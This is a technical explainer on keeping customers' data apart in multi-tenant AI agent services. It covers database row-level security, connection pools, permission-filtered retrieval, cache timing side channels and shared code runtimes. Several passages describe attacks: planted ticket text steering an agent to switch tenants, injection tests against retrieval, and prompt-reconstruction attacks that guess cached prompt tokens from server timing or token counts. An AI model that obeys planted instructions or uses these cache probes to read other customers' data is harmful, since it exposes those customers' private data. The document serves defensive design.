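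Microsoft's *Row-level security* describes two kinds of rule in SQL Server. A filter predicate silently hides rows from reads, updates and deletes, and a block predicate rejects forbidden writes with an error. A service that defines only the filter can still insert a row for the wrong tenant. SQL Server's policies also apply to table owners and database administrators, which PostgreSQL's do not by default, though an administrator can alter or drop the policy.

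The policies have gaps that an operator must close separately. A table that keeps old versions of its rows needs a second policy for the old versions, and a feature that records data changes can show those changes to some users regardless of the policy. People who can write their own SQL can infer a hidden value from whether a query causes an error. This is another reason to offer agents fixed queries instead of a tool that runs any SQL they write.

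Many services connect every user through the same database account, so the database can't identify the tenant from the login. In Microsoft's approach to this problem, the application stores the user or tenant in a session value after it connects. *sp_set_session_context* describes an option that makes the value read-only for the rest of the connection, but the option is off by default. Some products set the session value for the developer. *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* describes one that copies the claims in a user's token into the session, where SQL Server's policies can use them.

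The read-only option stops any SQL that runs later on the same connection from changing the tenant. Baig and colleagues say that PostgreSQL and SQL Server both reach the stronger level of protection directly, but PostgreSQL has no equivalent lock for a custom setting such as `app.tenant`. Code that can run arbitrary SQL on Dana's connection could change that setting to "birch". The PostgreSQL policy therefore protects well against forgotten filters but less well against a tool that accepts whole queries.

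MySQL has no built-in row-level security, as AWS notes in a guide to building a substitute from views, stored functions and triggers. A view is a saved query that other queries can use like a table. MySQL's *Stored Object Access Control* explains that a view can run with the privileges of a named account instead of those of the person using it. An operator can therefore give the application access only to filtered views. When Baig and colleagues tried this on their local copy, a query that named an underlying table got an "access denied" error.

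The views still need a setting that identifies the connection's tenant. Baig and colleagues store it in a MySQL user variable, which any statement on the connection can change with a plain `SET`, according to MySQL's *User-Defined Variables*. The views protect against a forgotten filter, but one injected SQL statement could switch the whole connection to another tenant. How well a service can contain its agents therefore depends partly on which database it already uses.

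Enforcement in the database engine can also fail because of a bug. Microsoft's *SESSION_CONTEXT* lists a known issue in SQL Server 2019 and later: the session value can give wrong results when the server runs a query in parallel and has reset the session for reuse. A setting that makes the SESSION_CONTEXT function run serially avoids the problem. A test on a personal blog, *SQL Server 2025 CU3 vs CU4* (2026), suggests that an update to the 2025 version stops the wrong results. The bug would also affect a row-level policy that reads the tenant from this value, so operators need to test isolation under heavy load as well as with single queries.

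### Why a list of tenants can slow every query

An entitlement that covers several tenants creates a performance problem unrelated to language models. An index on the tenant column is a sorted list of tenant IDs that points to each tenant's rows, so with the condition `tenant_id = 17`, the database can go straight to tenant 17's rows. But a filter below the application usually receives the permitted tenants as a list in a session variable, such as `[17, 23]` for Alder and Birch. The obvious way to use that list is to check each row's tenant against it.

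```sql
-- Tests every entry in the index
WHERE JSON_CONTAINS(@scope, CAST(t.tenant_id AS JSON))

-- Looks up each permitted tenant once
JOIN JSON_TABLE(@scope, '$[*]' COLUMNS (id INT PATH '$')) AS s
  ON t.tenant_id = s.id
```

The first version puts the tenant ID column inside a function. The index is sorted by tenant ID, not by the function's result, so the database has to read the whole index. The second version turns the list into a small temporary table and looks up each entry in the index.

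Baig and colleagues timed both on a large table with three permitted tenants. Both returned the same rows, but the first took a median of 5,781 ms, about 57 times as long as the second, which took 101 ms. Writing the tenants directly into the query as `IN (17, 23, 31)` took 81 ms, but it requires the application to assemble the filter for each query, which moving the filter into the database was meant to avoid.

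The faster version helps only where the tenant column has an index. About a fifth of the tables that the hotel service's tools can read had no such index, so every version read those tables in full. In another table, the tenant ID was stored as text while the service supplied numbers, and the conversion also kept the database from going directly to the right rows.

The guarded module took 452 ms for three tenants, even though it writes the tenants into each query, which should make it fast. It was slow because it also adds two conditions. One skips rows marked as deleted, and the other skips rows whose tenant has been deleted. Together they add 387 ms, of which the first accounts for 346 ms. Baig and colleagues had blamed the second, which looks more complicated, until they measured each separately.

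With larger entitlements, the module's queries suddenly become much slower.

| Tenants in the entitlement | Module, median ms | Database views, median ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 | 186 |
| 3 | 444 | 383 |
| 10 | 1,065 | 892 |
| 15 | **10,005** | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 | 1,549 |
| 30 | 10,819 | Not measured |

The database switches from the tenant index to the index on the deletion marker once a user has somewhere between 10 and 15 tenants. It then reads nearly all the data, however many tenants the user has. The manager with 40 customers would be well past that point and might wait ten seconds for each query. The views keep using the tenant index, so they are both safer and faster in this system.

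Baig and colleagues think that one index covering both the tenant and the deletion marker would remove most of the delay and the jump. They couldn't test this because they took their measurements on a read-only copy of the database. The exact threshold is unlikely to apply elsewhere, since it depends on one company's data and on MySQL 8.0, which reached its end of life in April 2026 according to Oracle's *HeatWave*. A team that adopts this design should time its queries with its largest customers' entitlements, because a test account with two tenants would not reveal the problem.

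A session limited to one working tenant doesn't need the list. Redgate's *Introduction to SQL Server Row-Level Security* advises keeping the filter to a simple comparison between a session value and an indexed column, which the database can handle like any other condition. Joins, subqueries and some functions in the filter slow every query on the table. Other conditions in the query can still undo the speed gain, as the module's time for a single tenant shows.

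### Connections that keep the last user's tenant

Services that pool database connections lend an open one to each request. Suppose Dana's request sets a connection's tenant to Alder and then returns the connection to the pool. The next request to use it comes from Lee, who works only at Birch. If the code fails to set the tenant again, perhaps because a background job skips that step, the row-level policy still filters correctly, but by the old tenant value, so the database returns Alder's tickets to Lee.

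Baig and colleagues instead open a new connection for each request, which takes a median of 638 ms, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They had called this delay negligible until they measured it. An agent that makes ten tool calls would spend more than six seconds connecting. They measured the delay over a virtual private network to a remote database, so a server next to its database would lose much less time. They now say that resetting the tenant each time a request borrows a connection would be a better design, although a faulty reset would cause the leak they wanted to prevent.

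Pooling software differs in what it resets. PgBouncer, a widely used pool for PostgreSQL, can assign a connection to a client either until the client disconnects or for only one transaction (a group of statements that succeed or fail together). PgBouncer's *Features* warns that transaction mode breaks ordinary `SET` commands. The command that sets Dana's tenant and the query that follows may run on different connections, so her query can run under somebody else's tenant, and her setting can apply to the next user of the first connection.

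Version 1.26.0 narrowed this gap in September. According to PgBouncer (2026), it now tracks all the settings that PostgreSQL reports to clients. From PostgreSQL 18, these include `search_path`, which determines the schema where the database looks for a table. Before this change, one client's `search_path` could affect other clients that later used the same connection, so a service that gives each tenant its own schema and switches between them by setting `search_path` could have sent one customer's query to another customer's tables. A follow-up release in October mentions several reported bugs in the new tracking that have not yet been fixed.

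The change doesn't cover operator-defined settings such as `app.tenant`. According to a copy of the newer feature list on Pigsty, `SET` works in transaction mode only for tracked parameters. It is safer to set the tenant in the same transaction as the query, using PostgreSQL's `SET LOCAL`, which expires when the transaction ends. Code that doesn't set a tenant then gets an error or no rows instead of the last user's data.

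The October release also fixed a flaw in how PgBouncer logs users in. Under certain settings, someone who knew one database user's password could log in as another user, including a superuser, and PostgreSQL's row-level security does not restrict superusers.

SQL Server users have also run into the stale-session problem. In the GitHub thread *dirty session*, a developer reported that a Node.js connection pool returned connections that still held the previous user's session values, and called this a security bug because row-level security relies on those values. A maintainer replied that the application has to clear them. If neither the pool nor the application does so, the read-only option at least exposes the mistake, because the next attempt to set a different tenant fails with an error.

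### Dana's other client

So far, Dana's token has listed only Alder. If it listed both clients, as tokens in the hotel service do, a call to `list_tickets(status="open")` could return Alder's and Birch's tickets together, even without an attacker. Scope confinement allows this. With a tenant argument, a well-behaved model would at least have limited the call to Alder's tickets, so removing the argument without setting a working tenant could make mixing more likely.

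Baig and colleagues allow a tool for selecting one of several permitted tenants. The server checks the selection, but the tool still lets the model choose the tenant, which the first rule prevented. The shopper can use the planted line to instruct the agent to select Birch and then list the tickets, reaching the same rows in two calls instead of one.

They reply that the selection is a choice "within the entitlement and never a widening of it". That is true, but it was also true of the tenant argument, which the server checked too. A selection tool also conflicts with their own wording of the first rule, which bars any argument whose value selects a tenant. The tool's real advantage is that it makes switching a separate event, which a service can record, question or forbid. The hotel service's audit log doesn't yet make full use of this, because it records which tables a query read but not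 which filter applied. If a query reads data for the wrong client of Dana's, its log entry looks the same as a correct one.

The most reliable solution is to prevent the model from switching between clients itself. Dana picks Birch from a menu, fixed code requests a new token for Birch alone, and the service starts a new conversation so that nothing from Alder remains in the context. No text in a ticket can affect any of these steps. This is less convenient for Dana, who can no longer give her agent one instruction that covers both clients.

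A service could keep more of that convenience by letting the agent choose the client once. The agent would select Alder based on Dana's opening request, before reading any tickets, and the server would then refuse to change the client until the conversation ended. A planted ticket would come too late to influence the choice. The agent could still misunderstand Dana or be misled by text saved in its memory from an earlier conversation, so the screen should show her which client it selected.

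The agent could also propose a switch for Dana to approve outside the conversation. This suits work that moves between clients a few times a day. It would suit the manager with 40 customers less well, because someone who approves dozens of switches a day will probably stop checking them.

Some operators may decide they don't need to restrict switching. In the hotel service, the users with large entitlements run portfolios of hotels. If one company owns a whole portfolio, moving figures between its hotels may harm nobody. But Alder and Birch are separate companies that hired the same consultant, and neither agreed to let the other see its customers' complaints. So an operator has to know who owns the tenants in each large entitlement before it accepts that entitlement as the boundary.

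### When the entitlement is wrong

None of the five rules checks whether the entitlement is correct. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that they "enforce the syntax of claims, not their truth". If an administrator means to add Lee to Birch's managers but clicks on Alder's group instead, the identity provider issues a correctly signed token for Alder, the database applies Alder's filter to every table, and Lee reads Alder's tickets.

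They did rebuild users' token claims from the service's own membership records, and their parser extracted the same tenants that the records listed. This is good evidence that the parser works, but the test can't detect mistakes in the membership records or in the tokens that the identity provider actually issues. It also can't detect a grant that was correct when made but is now out of date. If Dana's contract with Birch ends and nobody removes her from the group, every layer will keep letting her agent in.

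The parser can catch only malformed grants. It rejects any token that contains one, because ignoring just the bad grant could silently cut a user off from one tenant. That would look like an ordinary technical fault, and staff may take a long time to find the cause. This rule once locked a legitimate user out of all their hotels after someone had added them to the wrong level of the group list, so the parser now logs and skips that one kind of error.

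To find a valid but mistaken grant, somebody has to compare the list of users with the people who should be on it. The operator's staff may not know that Lee has no business at Alder, but Alder's administrator probably does. The service can help by showing each customer everyone who can read its data, including outside consultants and their agents, and by regularly asking the customer to confirm the list.

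## Shared search indexes, caches and runtimes, or separate ones

A correct entitlement and a filter on every database query don't cover everything an agent service stores. The helpdesk's agent also searches documents, reuses earlier answers, sends prompts to a model server and sometimes runs code it has written. If customers share the search index, cache, model server or code runtime, one customer's data can reach another without touching the ticket table. An operator can either add a tenant check to each component or give each customer its own copy.

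### Search that ranks by relevance

Agents often answer questions from documents such as manuals and company policies. The service splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To search, it converts the question in the same way and puts the passages with the closest embeddings into the model's context. Other search systems match keywords or combine the two methods.

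Arceo and Narsing point out that all these methods rank by relevance and none checks whether the person asking may read the result. Companies in similar businesses write similar documents, so the best match for one customer's question may belong to another customer. Arceo and Narsing write the condition for a secure search as

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ ∧ *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

*D* is the set of all documents in the index, *q* is the question, and θ is the score a document must exceed to count as relevant. *P* is the access policy, which determines whether user *u* may access each document *d*. A search may return a document only if its score exceeds θ and *P* allows *u* to access it.

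Suppose a clerk at Alder asks the agent how to handle a shopper who paid twice for one order, and θ is 0.80.

| Document | Owner | Relevance | Returned by relevance alone | Returned with the permission test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for duplicate payments | Birch | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| Complaint about a double charge | Birch | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Refund policy | Alder | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery times | Alder | 0.52 | No | No |

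If the search tests only for relevance, Birch's rules rank first, and the agent may quote Birch's refund limit to the clerk as if it were Alder's. If the search applies both tests, the agent sees only Alder's refund policy.

The formula checks what Dana may read but not which tenant she is working for, so the operator also has to check the tenant in her signed token. Without that check, the search would return the top three documents even while she is working for Alder.

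### Three invented tenants and 300 documents

Arceo and Narsing tested their design in OGX, an open-source system for running agents. They created three tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work, and gave each 100 synthetic documents with some overlap in topics. They compared four set-ups, which differed in whether they included a permission check and whether the agent's loop of model and tool calls ran in the client program or on the server.

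Each set-up received 300 ordinary questions, 300 questions in which a user of one tenant asked for another tenant's documents, and 90 prompt injections. Arceo and Narsing counted a search as a leak if it returned any passage the user had no right to read. Every leak was therefore cross-tenant access, although the tenants were invented.

| Where the agent's loop runs | Permission check | Requests for another tenant's documents that leaked | Injections that leaked |
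|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

The high leak rates are unsurprising, because the users asked for another tenant's documents and nothing stopped the search from finding them. The rates don't measure how often an honest question would return another customer's passage. A separate test that comes closer to measuring this used artificial embeddings that were nearly alike across tenants, and unchecked searches leaked in 52% of queries. A real service's rate would depend on how similar its customers' documents are.

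The zeros follow largely from the design. Once the service has excluded a passage, no wording of the question can bring it back, so the result doesn't depend on the model's resistance to injection. The tests are good evidence that the code applies its rules, but they provide little evidence about wrong ownership labels or faulty logins, which the threat model excludes. Arceo and Narsing replaced the login service with a simple stand-in for the tests.

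The permission check added about 19 ms to a search. The call to the login service took about 14 ms, finding the tenant's document store about 5 ms, and the policy decision less than 1 ms. The added time was roughly 4% of the 450 ms or so the model took to answer on the team's own hardware, and a smaller share of the three to seven seconds it took through an outside provider.

Moving the agent's loop to the server added much more overhead. Each request took about three seconds longer, and at high load the server handled about half as many requests as the client-side version. Arceo and Narsing still recommend the server-side version for tenants who don't trust one another, because a modified client could skip the permission check. They consider the client-side version a reasonable choice where all tenants trust one another.

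### Filtering during the search or after it

A service can apply the permission test at two points. The database can search only Alder's passages, or it can find the best matches among all customers' passages and let the service discard those that aren't Alder's. Both methods keep Birch's text from the clerk, but discarding results after the search can also hide Alder's own documents.

Arceo and Narsing measured this with a database that can't filter during the search. It fetched five times as many passages as it needed to fill five places, then removed the other tenants' passages.

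| Passages in the index | Share of relevant passages found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

Other tenants' passages had crowded out the right ones. If, for example, Alder owned 1 in 100 of the passages that match a question equally well, a batch of 25 would contain none of Alder's about 78% of the time (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). The agent might tell the clerk that Alder has no refund policy, and the clerk would have no reason to suspect that the search had failed.

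Databases that filter during the search avoid this problem. Arceo and Narsing recommend them for production and give pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus as examples. The operator then has to trust the database to apply the filter. OGX checks the results again after the search, so if the database ignored the filter, the user might get fewer documents but would not see any that they shouldn't.

Ra'fat recommends a separate index for each tenant where a shared one can't filter reliably. Separate indexes also prevent crowding out. In the test with artificial embeddings, a shared index with a permission check and a separate index for each tenant both put a relevant passage first every time, so better search results are no reason to use separate indexes if the shared one filters properly.

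### Saved answers

Many services save finished answers to avoid running the model again for the same question. If the cache key leaves out the tenant, someone at Birch who asks "What is our refund limit?" can get the answer the agent gave Alder. One security vendor attributed the Asana leak to a cache of this kind, but this is unconfirmed.

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) distinguishes caches that match only identical text from semantic caches, which match any question with a similar enough meaning. Adding a secret value for each tenant to the key isolates tenants in an identical-text cache but not in a semantic one, because "What is our refund limit?" means the same thing whoever asks it. The operator has to divide a semantic cache by tenant and search only the asking tenant's part.

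Without that division, outsiders can also use the cache to find out what others have asked. Addagada cites an earlier attack, InputSnatch, that probed semantic caches with related questions and extracted content at rates of 43% to 100% across thirteen areas of law.

### How a shared model server can reveal a prompt

Model servers also keep a key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results rather than finished answers. Before a model writes its first word, the server computes these results, called keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. Two prompts that start with the same text have the same keys and values up to the point where they differ, so the server can reuse the stored ones. Agents benefit greatly because their requests usually start with the same long instructions and tool descriptions.

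Reusing these values saves time that a customer can measure, even though the server never sends the values to another customer. With 2,119 shared tokens, Addagada's server took 149.6 ms to produce the first token without the cache and 32.8 ms with it. An attacker can therefore guess how somebody else's prompt begins and tell from the server's speed whether the guess was right. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) described this danger for both KV caches and semantic caches.

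*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer signal in the order of the replies. SGLang, a widely used model server, moves a waiting request forward if more of its opening text is already in the cache. An attacker can send several guesses at the next token, see which reply comes back early, add the confirmed token to the known text and repeat. A second language model suggests likely tokens, so the attacker doesn't have to try the whole vocabulary.

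Wu and colleagues tried the attack on 1,333 prompts from three public collections.

| What the attacker already knew | What the attacker wanted | Average success, including partial recovery | Recovered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | 95% | 1,075 (81%) |
| The template | The user's entries | 99% | 1,318 (99%) |
| The user's entries and the model's answer | The template | 98% | 1,247 (94%) |

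The most worrying attacker for a service like the helpdesk is one who knows the template, because every customer's agent may use the same wording with different names and order numbers. In one example, Wu and colleagues recovered a user's sex, age, weight and height with 60 guesses. Some words were much harder to find, such as "Frank" in a question about history, which took 4,093 guesses without any background knowledge, compared with 24 with some.

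These results come from one graphics processor running Llama 2, a model from 2023, in a laboratory, and the table's figures come from trials with only one other user. In a busier test, the attack recovered much shorter pieces once there were more than 200 users, because new requests pushed older values out of the cache. On a public cloud, the attacker's guesses might go to a different machine from the victim's prompt, a question Wu and colleagues left for later work. They reported the attack to SGLang's developers and several providers, and ByteDance acknowledged it.

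Some servers have since become harder to attack in this way. Addagada notes that vLLM, another common model server, now compares text in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker has to guess all 16 together. That means about 10⁸³ possibilities for free text, but at most 10⁸ for a form in which only an eight-digit account number varies. Checking whether one account number is in the cache takes a single request. An attacker at Birch could use such a check to learn that Alder had recently handled a certain shopper's account, without seeing any of the text.

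### One provider account behind every customer

Many operators rent a model from a provider and send all their customers' requests through one account. The provider may then treat those customers as a single user with a single cache. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of identity "key pooling" and studies relays, which are services that pass customers' requests on to model providers.

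In each test, the researchers sent four requests from two accounts they controlled, Alice and Bob. Alice sent a long random text, Bob sent the same text, Alice repeated it, and Bob sent an unrelated text. Each reply included the number of tokens the provider had read from its cache. In one typical result, the counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. Since the text was random and new, the 1,408 cached tokens in Bob's first request could only have come from Alice's request. An attacker doesn't need to measure response times, because the provider reports the count for billing.

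Sun and colleagues ran five open-source relays with a shared provider account, and all five let one customer detect another's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the five gives each customer a separate provider credential by default. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, they found the same effect for 12 of 28 popular model listings, while one showed no effect, 11 gave unclear results and four were not tested. On one OpenRouter route, the effect appeared in all five trials that used OpenRouter's own provider account and in none of the five in which each customer supplied a separate provider key.

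This is cross-tenant leakage, though only between test accounts, and it reveals far less than a missing tenant filter does. In most cases an attacker can confirm only that someone behind the same account recently sent a text the attacker already has, and can't tell who sent it. Sun and colleagues recovered unknown text on one production route, but it was only eight words, each from a known list of four, which amounts to 16 bits of information, or about two characters of plain text.

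The helpdesk can remove the simplest signal by not passing the provider's token counts on to its users, though differences in speed would remain. Giving each customer a separate cache at the provider may be impossible. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't sell extra organisations through its website. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces, so a helpdesk with 200 customers would have to put some of them in the same workspace. If the helpdesk uses Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic separates caches only by organisation.

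### What it costs to close the cache leak

The most direct defence is to stop customers from reusing one another's stored values. An operator can do this by mixing a secret value for each customer into the cache key, which vLLM supports. Computing the value takes about a microsecond, but the server then has to process the same opening text again for each customer.

Estimates of the resulting delay differ. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that separate caches delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter model. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) measured a delay of about 45% with a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. The estimates probably differ partly because workloads overlap to different degrees. In three sets of prompts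 that Chu and colleagues examined, the share of values that different users could reuse ranged from 9% to 63%.

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep more of the benefit.

| Defence | Reported cost or saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate everything | First token 2.3% to about 45% later | Loses all reuse between customers |
| Share only text that a classifier considers harmless | Cuts the delay from full separation by up to 41% | A mistake by the classifier can expose private text |
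| Share the common instructions and separate everything after them | Price rises by an estimated 1.7–2.5%, or about 93% of the speed benefit remains | Both figures are estimates |
| Share everything, but slow down replies to someone who seems to be guessing | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of full separation | The first guesses get through |

Chu and colleagues propose the classifier but do not rely on it alone. Their system treats new text as private until the check is complete, and makes text private again if the pattern of reuse looks suspicious.

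Yan and Zhang propose a system that counts how many different continuations people try after the same opening text. When there are too many, it delays replies so that a correct guess looks like a wrong one, while the processor carries on with other work. This protects better against attacks that need many guesses than against an attacker who wants to confirm one account number, because the first guess may already give the answer.

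The third row suits the helpdesk best because most of an agent's prompt is instructions and tool descriptions that are the same for every customer. The service would put those first and add the tenant's secret value where the customer's own material begins. Sun and colleagues calculated the rise in price by replaying 5,713 recorded requests. Addagada estimated the remaining speed benefit from hardware measurements but has not built this version, which current model servers don't support.

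The operator must also keep secrets out of the common part. If Birch has special instructions for its agent, they belong after the dividing point. An operator that rents its model also depends on the provider. At one provider, a field in the request kept customers' caches separate in all of Sun and colleagues' tests, but the provider doesn't promise that the field works as a security control.

### Code that runs beside another customer's

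Some agents write and run short programs, for example to turn a list of tickets into a spreadsheet. The machine that runs these programs, called the runtime, may also hold the session's files and credentials. In Google's Dialogflow CX, taking over the shared environment gave an attacker control of every chatbot in one project. If a runtime serves several customers, the same weakness could give one customer control of another's session.

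A report of this kind about Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, appeared on 24 September 2026. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026), an entry on a threat-tracking site, quotes a Reddit post about the flaw. According to the post, simple mistakes in session isolation made it possible to find, access and run code in Rovo sessions belonging to other users and tenants. If this is accurate, the flaw allowed access across tenants, unlike the Rovo flaws published in August, which stayed inside the victim's tenant.

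The flaw remains an allegation that neither Atlassian nor an independent researcher has confirmed. OffSeq's entry relies on that single post, which links to a longer write-up, and the rest of the entry is a machine-generated analysis that repeats the post's claims. The entry includes no response from Atlassian and lists no fix, and it leaves open whether the sessions belonged to real customers or test accounts.

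Whether or not the allegation is true, a service can block each step the post describes. It can list only the sessions that belong to the caller's user and tenant, block network connections between runtimes, and require a token for the right user and tenant before it runs any code. Starting a fresh runtime for each session and deleting it afterwards also prevents the next customer from finding leftover files.

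### The case for separate stacks

A separate stack gives each customer its own search index, caches, model server and runtimes. As with separate databases, the main advantage is that the operator doesn't have to find every place that needs a tenant check. Separation also guards against dangers that Arceo and Narsing exclude from their threat model, such as timing attacks.

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design. Its tenants are departments of one organisation, such as finance and human resources, so any leak in the tests would be between departments, not between customers. Each department has its own model instance, document index and access rules, on machines the organisation controls. The instances can run in separate containers, virtual machines or private clouds.

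When the user ends a conversation or a timer runs out, the "burn-after-use" part of the design deletes the conversation, any uploaded documents and the text the service extracted from them. This limits how long an agent retains what it has read, although the material stays in the context until the session ends.

Zhang and colleagues ran 55 tests of the separation, including attacks with stolen credentials for a document index and attempts to read other departments' data through shared logs. The design withstood 92% of them. In 72 tests of the deletion mechanism, deletion succeeded in an average of 76.75% of cases. The tests covered leftover data including text on the user's device, text on the server and images of the screen.

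Zhang and colleagues included stolen credentials and shared logs in their tests, while Arceo and Narsing, who found no leaks in their shared system, assumed that logins work correctly and that nobody has improper access to the infrastructure. The 92% therefore doesn't show that separate stacks leak more than that shared system. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining risk to badly configured credentials and to the systems that collect logs. Separate models and indexes can't contain a leak if every department's prompts end up in the same log.

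The main objection to giving each customer a model instance on separate hardware is cost. Zhang and colleagues put the hardware for one instance of a large model at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $100,000 each, a helpdesk with 200 customers would need $20 million of equipment, and much of it would be idle when customers weren't asking questions. Running many instances on the same hardware costs less, but customers then rely on software to keep the instances apart, as they do in a shared system.

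Upkeep also grows with the number of stacks. When a developer fixes a missing check in a shared system, the fix protects every customer at once. With 200 stacks, the operator has to install it 200 times, and a customer whose update fails stays exposed. Arceo and Narsing warn that separate copies fragment operations this way. In a shared system, however, one faulty update can expose every customer.

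An operator can therefore separate some parts and share others. Model weights are the easiest part to share, because they don't change with use unless the operator trains the model on customers' data. Runtimes are the strongest candidates for separation, because nobody can predict what code an agent will write. Customers can share a search index if it filters during the search, and a KV cache if they reuse only the common instructions. OGX supports shared installations, separate ones or a mix, so the helpdesk could serve most customers from one system and sell a separate stack to a bank.

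### Leaks that separation leaves open

| How data leaks | Does a separate stack for each customer prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A search returns another customer's document | Yes |
| A saved answer goes to the wrong customer | Yes |
| Guesses reveal part of another customer's prompt | Yes, if the model provider also separates the caches |
| One customer's code reaches another's session | Yes, unless the stacks share a network or credentials |
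| Every stack sends its logs to one place | **No** |
| One secret opens every stack | **No** |
| An administrator adds Lee to Alder's users by mistake | **No** |
| A planted complaint makes Alder's agent send out Alder's data | **No** |
| Dana's agent copies Alder's data into a reply at Birch | **No** |

BodySnatcher is a real example of a single secret that gives access to every stack, and the Salesloft theft had a similar effect. An operator that pays for separate stacks therefore also needs separate credentials for each one, and must check which outside services can reach more than one stack.

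Dana's agent can still carry data between her two clients if it connects to both stacks. Alder's log would show a permitted read, and Birch's log would show a permitted reply. Someone would have to compare the two logs to see the transfer, and separate companies have little reason to do that. A shared system has an advantage here because its operator can record that the session has read Alder's data and refuse to let it write to Birch.
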